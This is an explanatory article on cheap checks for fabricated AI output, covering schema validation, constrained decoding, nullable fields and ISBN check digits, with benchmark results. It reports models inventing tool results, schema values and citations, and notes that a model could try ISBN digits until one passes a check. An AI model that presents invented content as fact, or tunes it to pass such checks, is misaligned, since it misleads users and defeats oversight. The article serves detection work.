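# Cheap impossibility checks for fabricated AI output

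## What an impossibility check is and what it can prove

Language models sometimes present invented material as fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent book or the result of an experiment nobody ran. People usually find such material by comparing it with the truth, which takes time and often requires someone who knows the subject. An impossibility check is an easier test that doesn't need this comparison. It rejects output that could not be true whatever the facts are, such as a column of figures with the wrong total.

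Consider a made-up case. A user asks an AI agent, meaning a language model that works through a task with the help of tools, to run a small survey. The agent returns this summary:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork began | 9 June 2026 |
| Fieldwork ended | 2 June 2026 |
| Respondents | 48 |
| Answered yes | 31 |
| Answered no | 14 |
| Gave no answer | 5 |
| Share answering yes | 64.6% |
| Source of the questions | ISBN 978-0-19-853453-6 |
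| Median time to complete | 11 minutes |

Fieldwork cannot end a week before it begins, so at least one of the dates is wrong or the two have been swapped. The three counts of answers add up to 50, not 48, so at least one of those four numbers is wrong. The book number ends in a 6 where the ISBN formula requires a 2, so some digit is wrong or the whole number is invented. A checker can establish all of this without finding the book or telephoning a respondent. The percentage passes, since 31 out of 48 is 64.6%. The median of 11 minutes also passes, although it may be just as invented as the rest.

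Someone copying out the results of a real survey could have made every one of these mistakes, so they don't prove that the agent never ran the survey.

### Fabrication, honest error and stale facts

Fabrication is content that a model presents as a fact, source, result or action although nothing the model read, computed or did supports it. For human researchers, the *Research misconduct* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) similarly defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and it excludes honest error. To tell the two apart, the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that institutions examine the research record, such as raw data and laboratory notebooks, look for a pattern across the person's other papers, and consider whether most of the errors favoured the hypothesis. Almost all of that evidence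 lies outside the suspect result. A finding against a person also depends on whether they acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The definition for models leaves out intent because it is hard to establish, and depends only on whether anything supports the content.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated a simple form of fabrication. They gave models questions that only a tool could answer, then made the tool return something unusable. In their illustration, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns "#Zx!!" instead of a number. An honest model reports that the value is unreadable. Their labels count it as fabrication if a model either invents a balance, such as "$4,182.30", or passes on "#Zx!!" as the balance. An impossibility check catches only "#Zx!!", because a balance has to be a number. The invented sum passes because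 it has the form of a valid balance, and it could even be correct by luck.

An honest error has some real reading or calculation behind it. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), gives the example of a model that answers 50 when asked for 5 + 5 × 5. The right answer is 30, and adding before multiplying gives 50, so the model most likely miscalculated. The survey also includes a model that names "Sarah Collins in 2022" as the first person to travel to Mars. Both answers count as hallucinations, the field's broader word for fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported. A program can catch the first by redoing the arithmetic, but the second passes any test of form or arithmetic and can be ruled out only with knowledge of the world.

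A stale fact was true when the model learned it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer was wrong when they assessed it in December 2024, because the Paris games had taken place. They do not call this a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the model's training data. They contrast it with a model that describes the unusual collections of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Neither the stale answer nor the invented one is impossible on its face.

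Misattributed numbers are another case, and apparently a common one. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the claims without proper support matched a number in the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such numbers also mislead readers, but they are not fabrications in the sense above because the agent did produce them.

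### What the check may use

An impossibility check can use the output, the model's input, and fixed rules such as arithmetic, the calendar, the formula for an identifier's last digit, and the physical limits of a computer chip. In the survey, the date check needs only the output and the calendar. If the user had supplied a list of 45 people to question, the figure of 48 respondents would also fail a check against the input.

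Searching a library catalogue for the book is a lookup, because it consults a record outside the exchange. Practitioners often bundle lookups with checks on form. tianpan.co's *Annotation-Free Evaluation*, a guide for engineers, lists checking that every web address loads alongside checking that the output is valid JSON, a standard data format. But a correct citation can fail a lookup because the web page has since disappeared or the server is down for an hour, whereas a wrong total stays wrong. Lookups can also catch errors that impossibility checks cannot, such as a well-formed ISBN that belongs to no book. The border is a little blurry in practice, since a program that compares country codes with a stored list is doing something close to a lookup and will start rejecting good codes once the list is out of date.

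An implausibility check flags output that is unlikely but could be true. Statistical offices have long used both impossibility and implausibility checks, which they call edits. Fellegi and Holt set out the main theory in 1976, in a paper that the United Nations reprinted in *Statistical Data Editing* (1994). Some of their edits test a single field, such as the rule that an age should not be negative. Others test a combination of fields, such as the rules that a person under 15 should be single and that the acreages under separate crops should add up to the total acreage under cultivation.

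Fellegi and Holt showed that any such rule, however complicated, can be broken down into statements that a particular combination of values is not allowed. An edit in this form specifies a set of values for each field, and a record fails if its value in every field falls inside that field's set. For the marriage rule, the sets are "0 to 14" for age and "ever married" for marital status, and every other field can take any value. A record passes if it avoids every combination that someone thought to forbid and every combination ruled out as a logical consequence. For example, if children under 15 cannot be married and only married people can be listed as spouses, then a 12-year-old cannot be listed as a spouse, even though no written rule mentions that pair.

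Later work on these methods distinguished the impossible from the merely odd. Scholtus, in *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits*, divides the rules into two sets. Profit must equal turnover minus costs by definition, so a record that breaks that rule certainly contains an error, and the rule is a hard edit. A rule that flags profits above 60% of turnover is a soft edit, because such a profit is suspicious but firms occasionally earn that much. Impossibility checks on model output are hard edits, and implausibility checks are soft ones. Fellegi and Holt's method tacitly treats every edit as hard, so if it is given a soft edit, the program marks some correct values as errors.

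In the opening chapter of the United Nations volume, Dania Ferguson of the US Department of Agriculture describes an ingenious soft edit that tests the weekly weight of slaughtered hogs. The number of animals may hold steady from week to week, but their total weight should vary, so a weight that barely changes suggests that somebody carried forward an old figure. It would be useful to catch this kind of copying in a fabricated record, but the test can only raise a suspicion, because two weeks can happen to be alike.

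### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

If the rule is right and the program applies it properly, a failed check proves that the output contains something false. It does not prove that the AI made something up, since a typing error can make a total wrong just as easily. It also does not show which part of the output is wrong. Fellegi and Holt note that one generally knows which edits (checks) a record fails "but not which fields are causing the edit failures".

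Their remedy is to change as few fields as possible to make the whole record pass. In the survey's totals, raising the number of respondents to 50 fixes the sum but breaks the percentage, because 31 out of 50 is 62.0%. Cutting the yes answers to 29 also breaks the percentage. Changing the no answers to 12, or the missing answers to 3, fixes the sum without breaking anything else, so the error is probably in one of those two entries. Most automatic editing in official statistics still rests on this principle, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, although human editors working on the same data sometimes prefer to swap two entries, as most people would with the survey's dates.

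The principle assumes that errors are comparatively rare, as Fellegi and Holt state. This is reasonable for a questionnaire that a real farmer filled in, but not for a record that a model made up entirely. Such a record has no reliable fields to reason from, so a repair only makes the fabrication more consistent.

The rule can also be wrong or too strict. *Automatic editing with hard and soft edits* (Scholtus and Göksen, 2012) carries a notice from Statistics Netherlands that, because of rounding, some totals may not match the sum of the separate figures. Three equal shares of 33.3% add up to 99.9%, so a program that requires exactly 100% will reject a correct table. By definition, an impossibility check never fails a sound output, but in practice programs written as impossibility checks sometimes do, because of rounding, time zones or a misread column.

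A failed impossibility check is still much stronger evidence of an error than a failure to verify a claim. If a list of numbers adds up to 50 and the paper reports a total of 48, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, whereas a number with no known origin may well be right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces the numbers in an agent's paper back to its result files. Among the claims the program could not certify, human annotators judged 57% traceable in one sample and 72% in another, so treating those claims as false would have thrown out more good numbers than bad.

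A pass shows only that the output broke none of the rules tested. If the agent swapped the two dates, changed the missing answers to 3 and ended the ISBN in a 2, the survey would pass every test described so far, even though nobody had answered it.

### How far each result should move an opinion

Two rates determine how much weight a failure or a pass deserves. The catch rate is the share of fabricated outputs that fail a check, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that fail it.

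Casting out nines, an arithmetic check that the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described around the year 950, has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses some kinds of error entirely. One adds up the digits of each number in a calculation, repeats this until a single digit remains, and does the same calculation with those digits. In 347 × 28 = 9,716, the factors reduce to 5 and 1, whose product is 5, and 9,716 also reduces to 5. The wrong answer 9,816 reduces to 6, so it fails. A correct product always passes because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. The test catches about eight in nine random wrong answers, but it misses every answer whose only error is two swapped digits, such as 9,176, because the order of the digits does not affect their sum. A catch rate therefore applies only to the mix of errors it was measured on, and one measured on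 typing errors may be a poor guide to how well a check catches what a model invents.

Now let *p* be the share of outputs that are fabricated before any checking, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. If every output is either fabricated or sound, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

P(fabricated, given a failure) = *pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

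P(fabricated, given a pass) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of outputs are fabricated, and that a check catches 30% of them and wrongly fails 1% of sound outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 30 of the 100 fabricated ones fail, as do 9 of the 900 sound ones. Failing the check therefore raises the probability that an output is fabricated from 10% to 30/39, or about 77%. Of the 961 outputs that pass, 70 are fabricated, so passing lowers the probability only to about 7.3%.

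The calculation leaves out honest errors, such as those a tired clerk makes. Suppose that another 100 of the 1,000 outputs contain an honest error, and that these also fail the check 30% of the time. Of the 800 sound outputs that remain, 8 fail, so there are 68 failures in all. Of these, 60 (88%) are either fabricated or contain an honest error, but only 30 (44%) are fabricated. A failed check can therefore be a very good reason to reject an output and still be a poor reason to accuse a model of making things up.

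The starting share matters as much as the quality of the check, and it can vary enormously within one system. Sethi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with a prompt of the sort a company might deploy. When the tool reported its own failure, none of the answers were dishonest, a label that covers fabrications and false excuses for not answering. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the requested value, 45.3% were. With the catch rate still at 30% and the false-alarm rate at 1%, and honest errors set aside again, the two formulas give:

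| Fabricated before checking | Fabricated among failures | Fabricated among passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 45% | 96% | 37% |

When fabrication is rare, most outputs that fail the check are false alarms, even if the false-alarm rate is only 1%. When fabrication is common, more than a third of the outputs that pass are fabricated. A pass is reassuring only if the catch rate is high. For example, if 10% of outputs are fabricated, the check must catch 91% of them to reduce the fabricated share of passing outputs to 1%.

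## Schema, type and format checks

Programs that use a model's output usually need a record with named fields, because they cannot reliably pick facts out of prose. Most use JSON, a format that lists each field's name and value. A schema specifies which fields the record must have and what each may contain, and a small program called a validator compares the record with the schema. The validator needs only those two texts, so few checks take less work to run.

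### How a validator reads a schema

Imagine an email that reads "Invoice for the leaflets attached: €1,250, dated 2 June 2026. Marlow Print." A company wants a model to turn emails like this into records with four fields: the date, the amount, the rate of value-added tax (VAT) and whether anyone has paid. The email gives the first two and does not mention the others. A tight schema for the record might look like this:

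```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "required": ["date", "amount", "vat_rate", "status"],
  "properties": {
    "date":     {"type": "string",
                 "pattern": "^20[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
    "vat_rate": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 30},
    "status":   {"enum": ["paid", "unpaid", "overdue"]}
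  }
}
```

The validator's work comes down to five steps:

1. It reads the text as JSON. A missing bracket is enough to fail the record.
2. It confirms that the record is an "object", meaning a set of named fields.
3. It looks for each name on the "required" list. Only the name matters here, so a field that contains null, JSON's mark for "no value", counts as present.
4. It rejects any field that the schema does not name, because "additionalProperties" is false.
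5. It tests each value against the rules for its field. The amount must be a number above zero, the VAT rate must lie between 0 and 30, the status must equal one of the three listed words (an enumeration, or "enum"), and the date must fit the pattern.

*JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) describes some traps in the rules. A pattern can match any part of a string unless ^ and $ tie it to the start and end, as they do here. Without them, "not before 2026-06-02" would pass as a date. The "format" keyword covers dates, email addresses and the like, but validators do not enforce it by default. Even when they do, they check only that an email address is well formed, not that it exists. No keyword adds up several fields, compares two dates or computes a check digit, so those tests need separate code.

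A loose version of the schema would keep the types (text for the date and status, numbers for the other two) and drop every other rule. The two versions treat possible entries as follows:

| Entry | Kind | Loose schema | Tight schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: "about a thousand" | Invented | Fails | Fails |
| Amount: −1250 | Invented | Passes | Fails |
| Date: "mid-July" | Invented | Passes | Fails |
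| VAT rate: 200 | Invented | Passes | Fails |
| Extra field, order number: "PO-4471" | Invented | Passes | Fails |
| Date: "2026-13-45" | Invented | Passes | Passes |
| Amount: 1520 | Invented | Passes | Passes |
| VAT rate: 20 | Invented | Passes | Passes |
| Status: "paid" | Invented | Passes | Passes |
| Status: "not stated" | Honest | Passes | Fails |
| No VAT rate given | Honest | Passes | Fails |

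The tight schema rejects five of the nine inventions, and the loose one rejects one. Enforcing the date format would also catch the thirteenth month. The other three inventions are ordinary invoice entries, and no rule about form could exclude them without also excluding real invoices. The tight schema also rejects both honest ways of handling a fact missing from the email.

Tightening the schema may not make the values much more accurate. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten forms, compared templates with and without predefined categories for some fields. It reports that adding the categories improved results by only about 1–3% for the best models, though the change affected a small subset of the fields.

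### How constrained decoding guarantees a pass

A developer can run the validator on a finished record and ask the model to try again if the record fails. Constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, instead prevents the model from writing an invalid record. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one. With constrained decoding, the software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid records. After each token, it works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of a record but not halfway through a field's name.

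Suppose the model reaches the payment status in the invoice record, where each possible answer is a single token, and gives "not stated" a probability of 90%, "unpaid" 6%, "paid" 3% and "overdue" 1%. The schema does not allow "not stated", so its probability drops to zero and the other three scale up to 60%, 30% and 10%. The finished record will most likely read "unpaid", with no sign that the model originally gave this answer a 6% chance.

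OpenAI trained its model on complicated schemas, which brought compliance to 93% on its own benchmark. Adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%. Output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or hits a length limit before completing the record.

Once a developer enforces a schema in this way, passing it is no evidence that a record is true. Fabricated and genuine records all pass, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero. If 10% of the records are fabricated, so are 10% of those that pass. The schema keeps negative amounts out of the company's books by making the model write a positive amount, which may be just as invented.

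When a schema is not enforced, failing it is some evidence of a problem, but mostly of problems other than fabrication. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) contains 93,695 records that models extracted from web pages in 2025 for users of a scraping tool. About 3.5% failed their schemas. The researchers attribute these failures to truncated answers, refusals, pages that had not loaded properly and pages that were mainly images or video. The share of valid records also fell from 98% to 20% once a schema had seven or more levels of nesting. Most of the records came from GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. In a later test on part of the data, GPT-5.6 complied with 98% of schemas that deep.

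### Valid records with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how far validity and correctness diverge. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference that people had written and a model had cross-checked. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. All the models received the scans and recordings as written transcripts, so the scores do not depend on eyesight or hearing. For each kind of source, the model with the most accurate values did as follows:

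| Source | Records | Best model | Values exactly right | Valid records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Images | 209 | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

Invalid records scored zero, but this explains little of the gap, since leaving them out would raise the audio figure only to about 28%. For another model, Qwen3-235B, a validity check alone would have missed the drop in accuracy. Its share of correct values fell from 81.1% on text to 21.7% on audio, while its share of valid records was 98.2% on text and 98.3% on audio.

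These figures count errors of every kind, and the scoring is harsh. A model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the reference has "American", or for listing the right items in the wrong order. Even with partial credit for overlapping words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores only 46.4% on audio. Some errors are clearly unsupported values. In one meeting, the participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target market as "25 to 35".

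Brach and colleagues had GPT-5-nano extract the data again from part of their collection and discarded every record that broke its schema. Three of them then compared every value in 100 of the surviving records with the web page. They changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%), removed 44 and added 23. All 100 records complied with their schemas, but only 23 needed no edits. The 31.7% is not a rate of fabrication, because the annotators also replaced paraphrases with the page's own wording and filled in values that the model had missed. But they started from the model's drafts, so they may have accepted some values they would not have written themselves.

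The gap between validity and accuracy can also be small. Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, filled in 1,777 US government forms with synthetic data and asked models to read them back. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of the fields exactly right, and several other models exceeded 94%. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, ran five business tasks through six software set-ups. Three produced valid records almost every time, with average quality scores of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. A valid record is therefore probably right if it came from a clean form and probably wrong if it came from a long meeting, but the validator passes both.

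### The constraint tax

Enforcing a schema can also change the answers. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three very small models on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. One version of the test only asked for JSON in the prompt, and another enforced a schema through constrained decoding. Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, and the share of records that were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

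The share of records that were both valid and right barely moved, from 12.0% to 11.0%, so nearly all of the extra valid but wrong records replaced records that would have been invalid. That is still a loss for developers, because a program could have caught the invalid records and asked again. Enforcement also lowered the total share of correct answers, including those in invalid JSON, from 19.7% to 11.0%.

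A second experiment isolates the harm better. Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every record was valid both with a prompt alone and with the same schema enforced, but enforcing the schema lowered the share of correct records from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures with the schema enforced, the model got only the length of the meeting wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which was valid because the schema only required the length to be a whole number of at least 1. A maximum of 120 would have blocked that booking, but the model would still have had to write some other number, and nobody could have booked a real three-hour meeting.

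It is unclear how far this extends to larger models. The largest model Ray tested, with 3 billion parameters, still lost 15.3 percentage points of accuracy on the short problems, while one of the three smaller models gained accuracy because its unaided JSON was so bad. When Singh and colleagues tried enforcement on three much stronger models, using the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five ways of requesting JSON across 22 models and 995 test emails. The choice of method helped the less reliable models produce valid structure but also increased the number of wrong values.

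As a remedy, Ray suggests letting the model solve the problem freely and then putting the answer into the required form. In a small trial with four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start.

### Required fields with no way to say "unknown"

All of those questions had answers. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what happens when the input does not contain the answer. The main test used social media posts that came with a count of likes and replies but no text from the replies. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting, which nobody could know from the input. The models answered in prose, in JSON where every field allowed null or "insufficient evidence", or in JSON where every field needed a real value. Each model answered at least 40 times in each format, and fabricated a reaction at these rates:

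| Model | Prose | JSON with an "unknown" option | JSON with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is very clear for GPT-5.5, which fabricated in 1 of 40 attempts in prose and in all 40 when the schema required a value. The form can't be the main cause for most of the other models, since eight of the nine open-weight models invented a reaction at least 82% of the time even in prose. The prose figures are somewhat less certain than the JSON figures, because a model judge scored the prose and a simple program scored the JSON.

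Haiku went from 55% to zero because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. In this test, a schema validator would have rejected all 40 of Haiku's honest refusals and accepted all 40 of GPT-5.5's fabrications.

A second set of inputs, support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, shows which fields lead to fabrication. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, list the complaints and give a representative quotation. It invented the mood in all 20 tickets, complaints in 3 and a quotation in none. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available", but the list of moods had no such option. The enumeration in the invoice schema has the same defect, because it excludes "not stated" along with nonsense such as "probably paid".

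Telling the model not to guess may not help. Usman added an instruction not to infer people's reactions, but when values were required, it made no difference for four of six models, though with only 10 attempts each.

### Nullable fields as a remedy

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* warns that the model's efforts to follow a schema "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to it. The obvious fix is to let a field be empty. The service requires every field, but a developer can make a value optional in practice by allowing null as one of its types.

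This worked very well for GPT-5.5, which used the "unknown" option every time, and fairly well for Opus. It did little for most of the others. With the option, ten of the thirteen models fabricated at a rate within nine points of their rate in prose. The most likely explanation is that a nullable field helps only if the model already detects that the evidence is missing. Usman also enforced a schema with the option on five open-weight models, so that "insufficient evidence" or null was always available as a next token. In 200 attempts, they never used it for the public's mood, the themes of the replies or the sample reaction. They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, in records where they had already invented the rest.

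Nullable fields are also easy to get wrong. According to *JSON Schema* in the documentation for Ajv, a widely used validator, making a field nullable does not add null to its list of permitted values, so the developer has to add it there too. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a temperature unit may be text or null, but the list contains only "F" and "C", so null would fail under the specification's rules.

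Some prompts instruct models to invent a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, tells models that cannot find a required value to use the schema's default or, if there is no default and the field has a fixed list of options, the first item on the list. In the invoice schema, that would mark every invoice with an unclear payment status as paid.

To repair the invoice schema, the company should let the VAT rate be a number or null and add null to the list of statuses. The model could then fill in the date and the amount and leave the other two fields empty. The schema would still reject a VAT rate of 200, but it would also still accept an invented rate of 20 and an invented status of "paid". It would also accept a null if the email had stated the VAT rate and the model had overlooked it. To tell a correct null from a missed value, someone has to compare the record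 with the source. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of business documents, does this with reference answers, counting a null as correct if the document leaves the field blank and as a miss otherwise.

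## Check digits and the form of identifiers

A schema can require an International Standard Book Number (ISBN) to have 13 digits, but checking that the digits are consistent takes separate code, which recomputes the last digit, called the check digit, from the others. The rule for computing it differs between the ten-digit ISBNs that agencies assigned until the end of 2006 and the 13-digit ISBNs they have assigned since.

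### The two ISBN rules

For a 13-digit ISBN, one multiplies the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds up the products. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 978-0-306-40615-7 works out as follows:

| Digit | 9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 9 | 21 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 15 | 7 |

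The products add up to 100, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the 4 as a 5, its product rises from 12 to 15 and the total becomes 103, which fails.

For a ten-digit ISBN, the weights run from 10 down to 1, and the weighted digits must add up to a multiple of 11. The older form of the same number is 0-306-40615-2, and its products add up to 132, or 12 × 11. When the last digit would have to be 10, the publisher prints an X.

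Both rules catch every error in a single digit. In a 13-digit number, changing a digit by *d* shifts the total by *d* or 3*d*, and neither is a multiple of 10 when *d* is between 1 and 9. The 13-digit rule misses some swaps, however. Swapping neighbours *a* and *b* shifts the total by 2(*a* − *b*), which is a multiple of 10 whenever the digits differ by 5, so 978-0-306-40615-7 still passes when it is miscopied as 978-0-306-40165-7. This affects 10 of the 90 possible pairs of different neighbours. The rule also misses every swap of two digits that have one other digit between them, because both have the same weight.

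The ten-digit rule catches all of these swaps. Exchanging digits *a* and *b* with weights *v* and *w* shifts the total by (*v* − *w*)(*a* − *b*). Both factors are non-zero and smaller than 11 in absolute value, so 11, being prime, cannot divide their product. The 13-digit ISBN lost this protection because it had to match the format of retail barcodes, which have no X.

### The chance that an invented number passes

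For any first twelve digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits makes the total a multiple of 10. If a model picks the last digit at random, the number therefore passes one time in ten, however the model chose the first twelve. For a ten-digit ISBN, the chance is one in eleven, because the last character can be any of the ten digits or an X. The chance is about the same if the model never writes an X, because the correct last character is a digit about ten times in eleven, and the model then picks the right digit one time in ten.

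The check therefore catches 90% or 91% of such invented numbers, and the chance of catching at least one rises quickly when an article cites several books with invented numbers. Three invented 13-digit ISBNs would all pass in only one article in a thousand.

Only additional check digits, not a cleverer formula, would lower the chance that a random number passes. In 1969 the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff published a check digit that catches every single-digit error and every swap of adjacent digits without needing an X, but one random number in ten still passes. International bank account numbers have two check digits, so about one random number in a hundred passes.

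The true catch rate is probably below 90%, because models do not always pick digits at random. A model that reproduces a real ISBN from its training data also reproduces the correct check digit. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, an advice page for its volunteers, shows a ChatGPT passage on Ohm's law that cites a textbook on electric circuits with the ISBN 9780470521571. The products add up to 110, so the number passes. But ChatGPT gave no page number, so the citation does little to help a reader verify the passage.

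A failed check also does little to separate inventions from typing errors, because the 13-digit rule catches 90% of random inventions, all single wrong digits and about eight in nine swaps of adjacent digits. A library catalogue can help to tell them apart. In a failed 13-digit number, each of the ten digits after the 978 has exactly one replacement that makes the number valid. If one of the ten resulting numbers belongs to the cited book, somebody probably mistyped the number. If none of them does, and swapping adjacent digits doesn't produce the book's number either, invention becomes more likely.

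### Broken ISBNs on Wikipedia

In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's hacker conference in December 2025, Mathias Schindler described how he found machine-written articles by accident. He had used a language model, Claude, to write a tool for finding and fixing broken ISBNs in Wikipedia, and he expected mostly typing errors. The tool also led him to text that language models had generated, complete with invented references. He explained that models are good at plausible prose but "for now" often get the check digits of identifiers wrong.

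He then contacted the editors who had added the text without saying where it came from. He concluded that many had meant to help and did not understand the risk of using unverified model output.

The case shows that the check works on real articles, but it can't show what share of machine-written articles the check catches. A search for invalid ISBNs misses machine-written articles that cite no books and those whose ISBNs are all valid.

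The search also turns up invalid ISBNs that an editor copied correctly from a real book. Schindler pointed out that some publishers do not understand the check digit and just add one to their previous number. Library software often has a box that a cataloguer can tick to confirm that an invalid number appears in the book. The Library of Congress also lists such books, usually with the label "Cancelled ISBN". An invalid ISBN therefore does not prove that the book does not exist. The ISBN in the made-up survey at the start might also have been a faithful copy of a publisher's mistake.

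Human errors are common as well. A volunteer who searched a copy of German Wikipedia from October 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT, found more than 1,500 problematic ISBNs. In some, the only problem was a lowercase x where the standard requires a capital.

### Wikipedia's rules on invalid identifiers

English Wikipedia nevertheless accepts invalid identifiers as evidence of machine writing. Its volunteers normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days. In 2025 they adopted a rule, known as G15, that lets an administrator skip the discussion if an article is clearly AI-generated and the person who submitted it did not review it. According to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, a press report on the new rule, administrators look for three main signs:

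- text addressed to the user, such as "I hope that helps!"
- nonsensical citations, including those with the wrong authors
- references that do not exist, such as dead links, ISBNs with invalid check digits, and DOIs that lead nowhere (a DOI, or digital object identifier, is a code that publishers attach to journal articles)

An invalid ISBN suits this rule quite well because the administrator only has to decide whether anyone reviewed the article. Wikipedia's citation software shows a warning next to an invalid ISBN, so an editor who had read the references would probably have noticed it.

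The rule was still in force in October 2026. It covers only the most objective signs, according to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, and a high score from an AI-text detector is not a valid reason for deletion under it. Anyone can recalculate an ISBN's check digit by hand, but not a detector's score. A failed check carries less weight on the advice page, where an invalid check digit very likely means the ISBN is wrong, and a wrong ISBN may mean the reference is invented.

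A newer guideline, Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, applies to users with a history of adding AI text. Under certain conditions, other editors may undo such a user's similar contributions without reviewing each one. The guideline does not involve identifiers.

It is unclear whether newer models still get check digits wrong, because the evidence since Schindler's talk is indirect. In October 2026, the advice page listed the most common signs of new AI text, apart from the unambiguous ones. The list included Markdown formatting, AI-written edit summaries and vague statements that two things are connected, but not invalid ISBNs. Models may have improved, or the other signs may just be more common. A model with the right tools should rarely get the digit wrong, since it can copy a real ISBN from the web, calculate the digit with a line of code, or try numbers until one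 passes.

### Identifiers without a check digit

References to research papers, which usually carry a DOI instead of an ISBN, are a large part of the problem. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report *Nature*'s estimate that AI may have put invalid references into tens of thousands of works published in 2025.

A DOI consists of a prefix that begins with "10.", a slash, and a string that the publisher chooses. It has no check digit, so checking its form can catch little more than a missing slash or a malformed prefix.

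*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much fabrication such a test misses. In June 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for six literature reviews on three mental disorders. Of the 176 citations it produced, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. The share was 6% for major depressive disorder, which is heavily studied, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

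GPT-4o supplied a DOI for 33 of the 35 fabricated citations. Of these 33 DOIs, 21 (64%) were real but led to unrelated articles, and the other 12 were invalid or did not work. Checking the form of the DOIs could not have caught the 21, because they were valid.

In a similar example from Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, ChatGPT cited two nonexistent papers in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal. One has the DOI 10.1109/PROC.1967.6033, which contains an abbreviation of the journal's name and the supposed year of publication but belongs to a different article. The supposed author, C. L. Fortescue, had been dead for more than 30 years by 1967. Many publishers number their papers in sequence, so a guessed DOI that follows the usual pattern has a good chance of matching a real one. This may be why so many of GPT-4o's invented DOIs worked.

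People also attach real identifiers to the wrong things. PubMed, a database of medical papers, gives each paper a number without a check digit. Between 2018 and 2023, a design fault in one of Wikipedia's editing tools led many editors to insert low PubMed numbers by accident. As a result, a list of Disney television films cited paper number 9, which is about rat livers.

### Where form ends and lookup begins

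For a 13-digit ISBN, the possible tests run from pure form to pure lookup:

| Question | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Does it have 13 digits and begin with 978 or 979? | The number |
| Does the check digit fit? | The number and the formula |
| Has the ISBN agency opened this range of numbers? | An up-to-date list of ranges |
| Does the number belong to a book? | A library catalogue |
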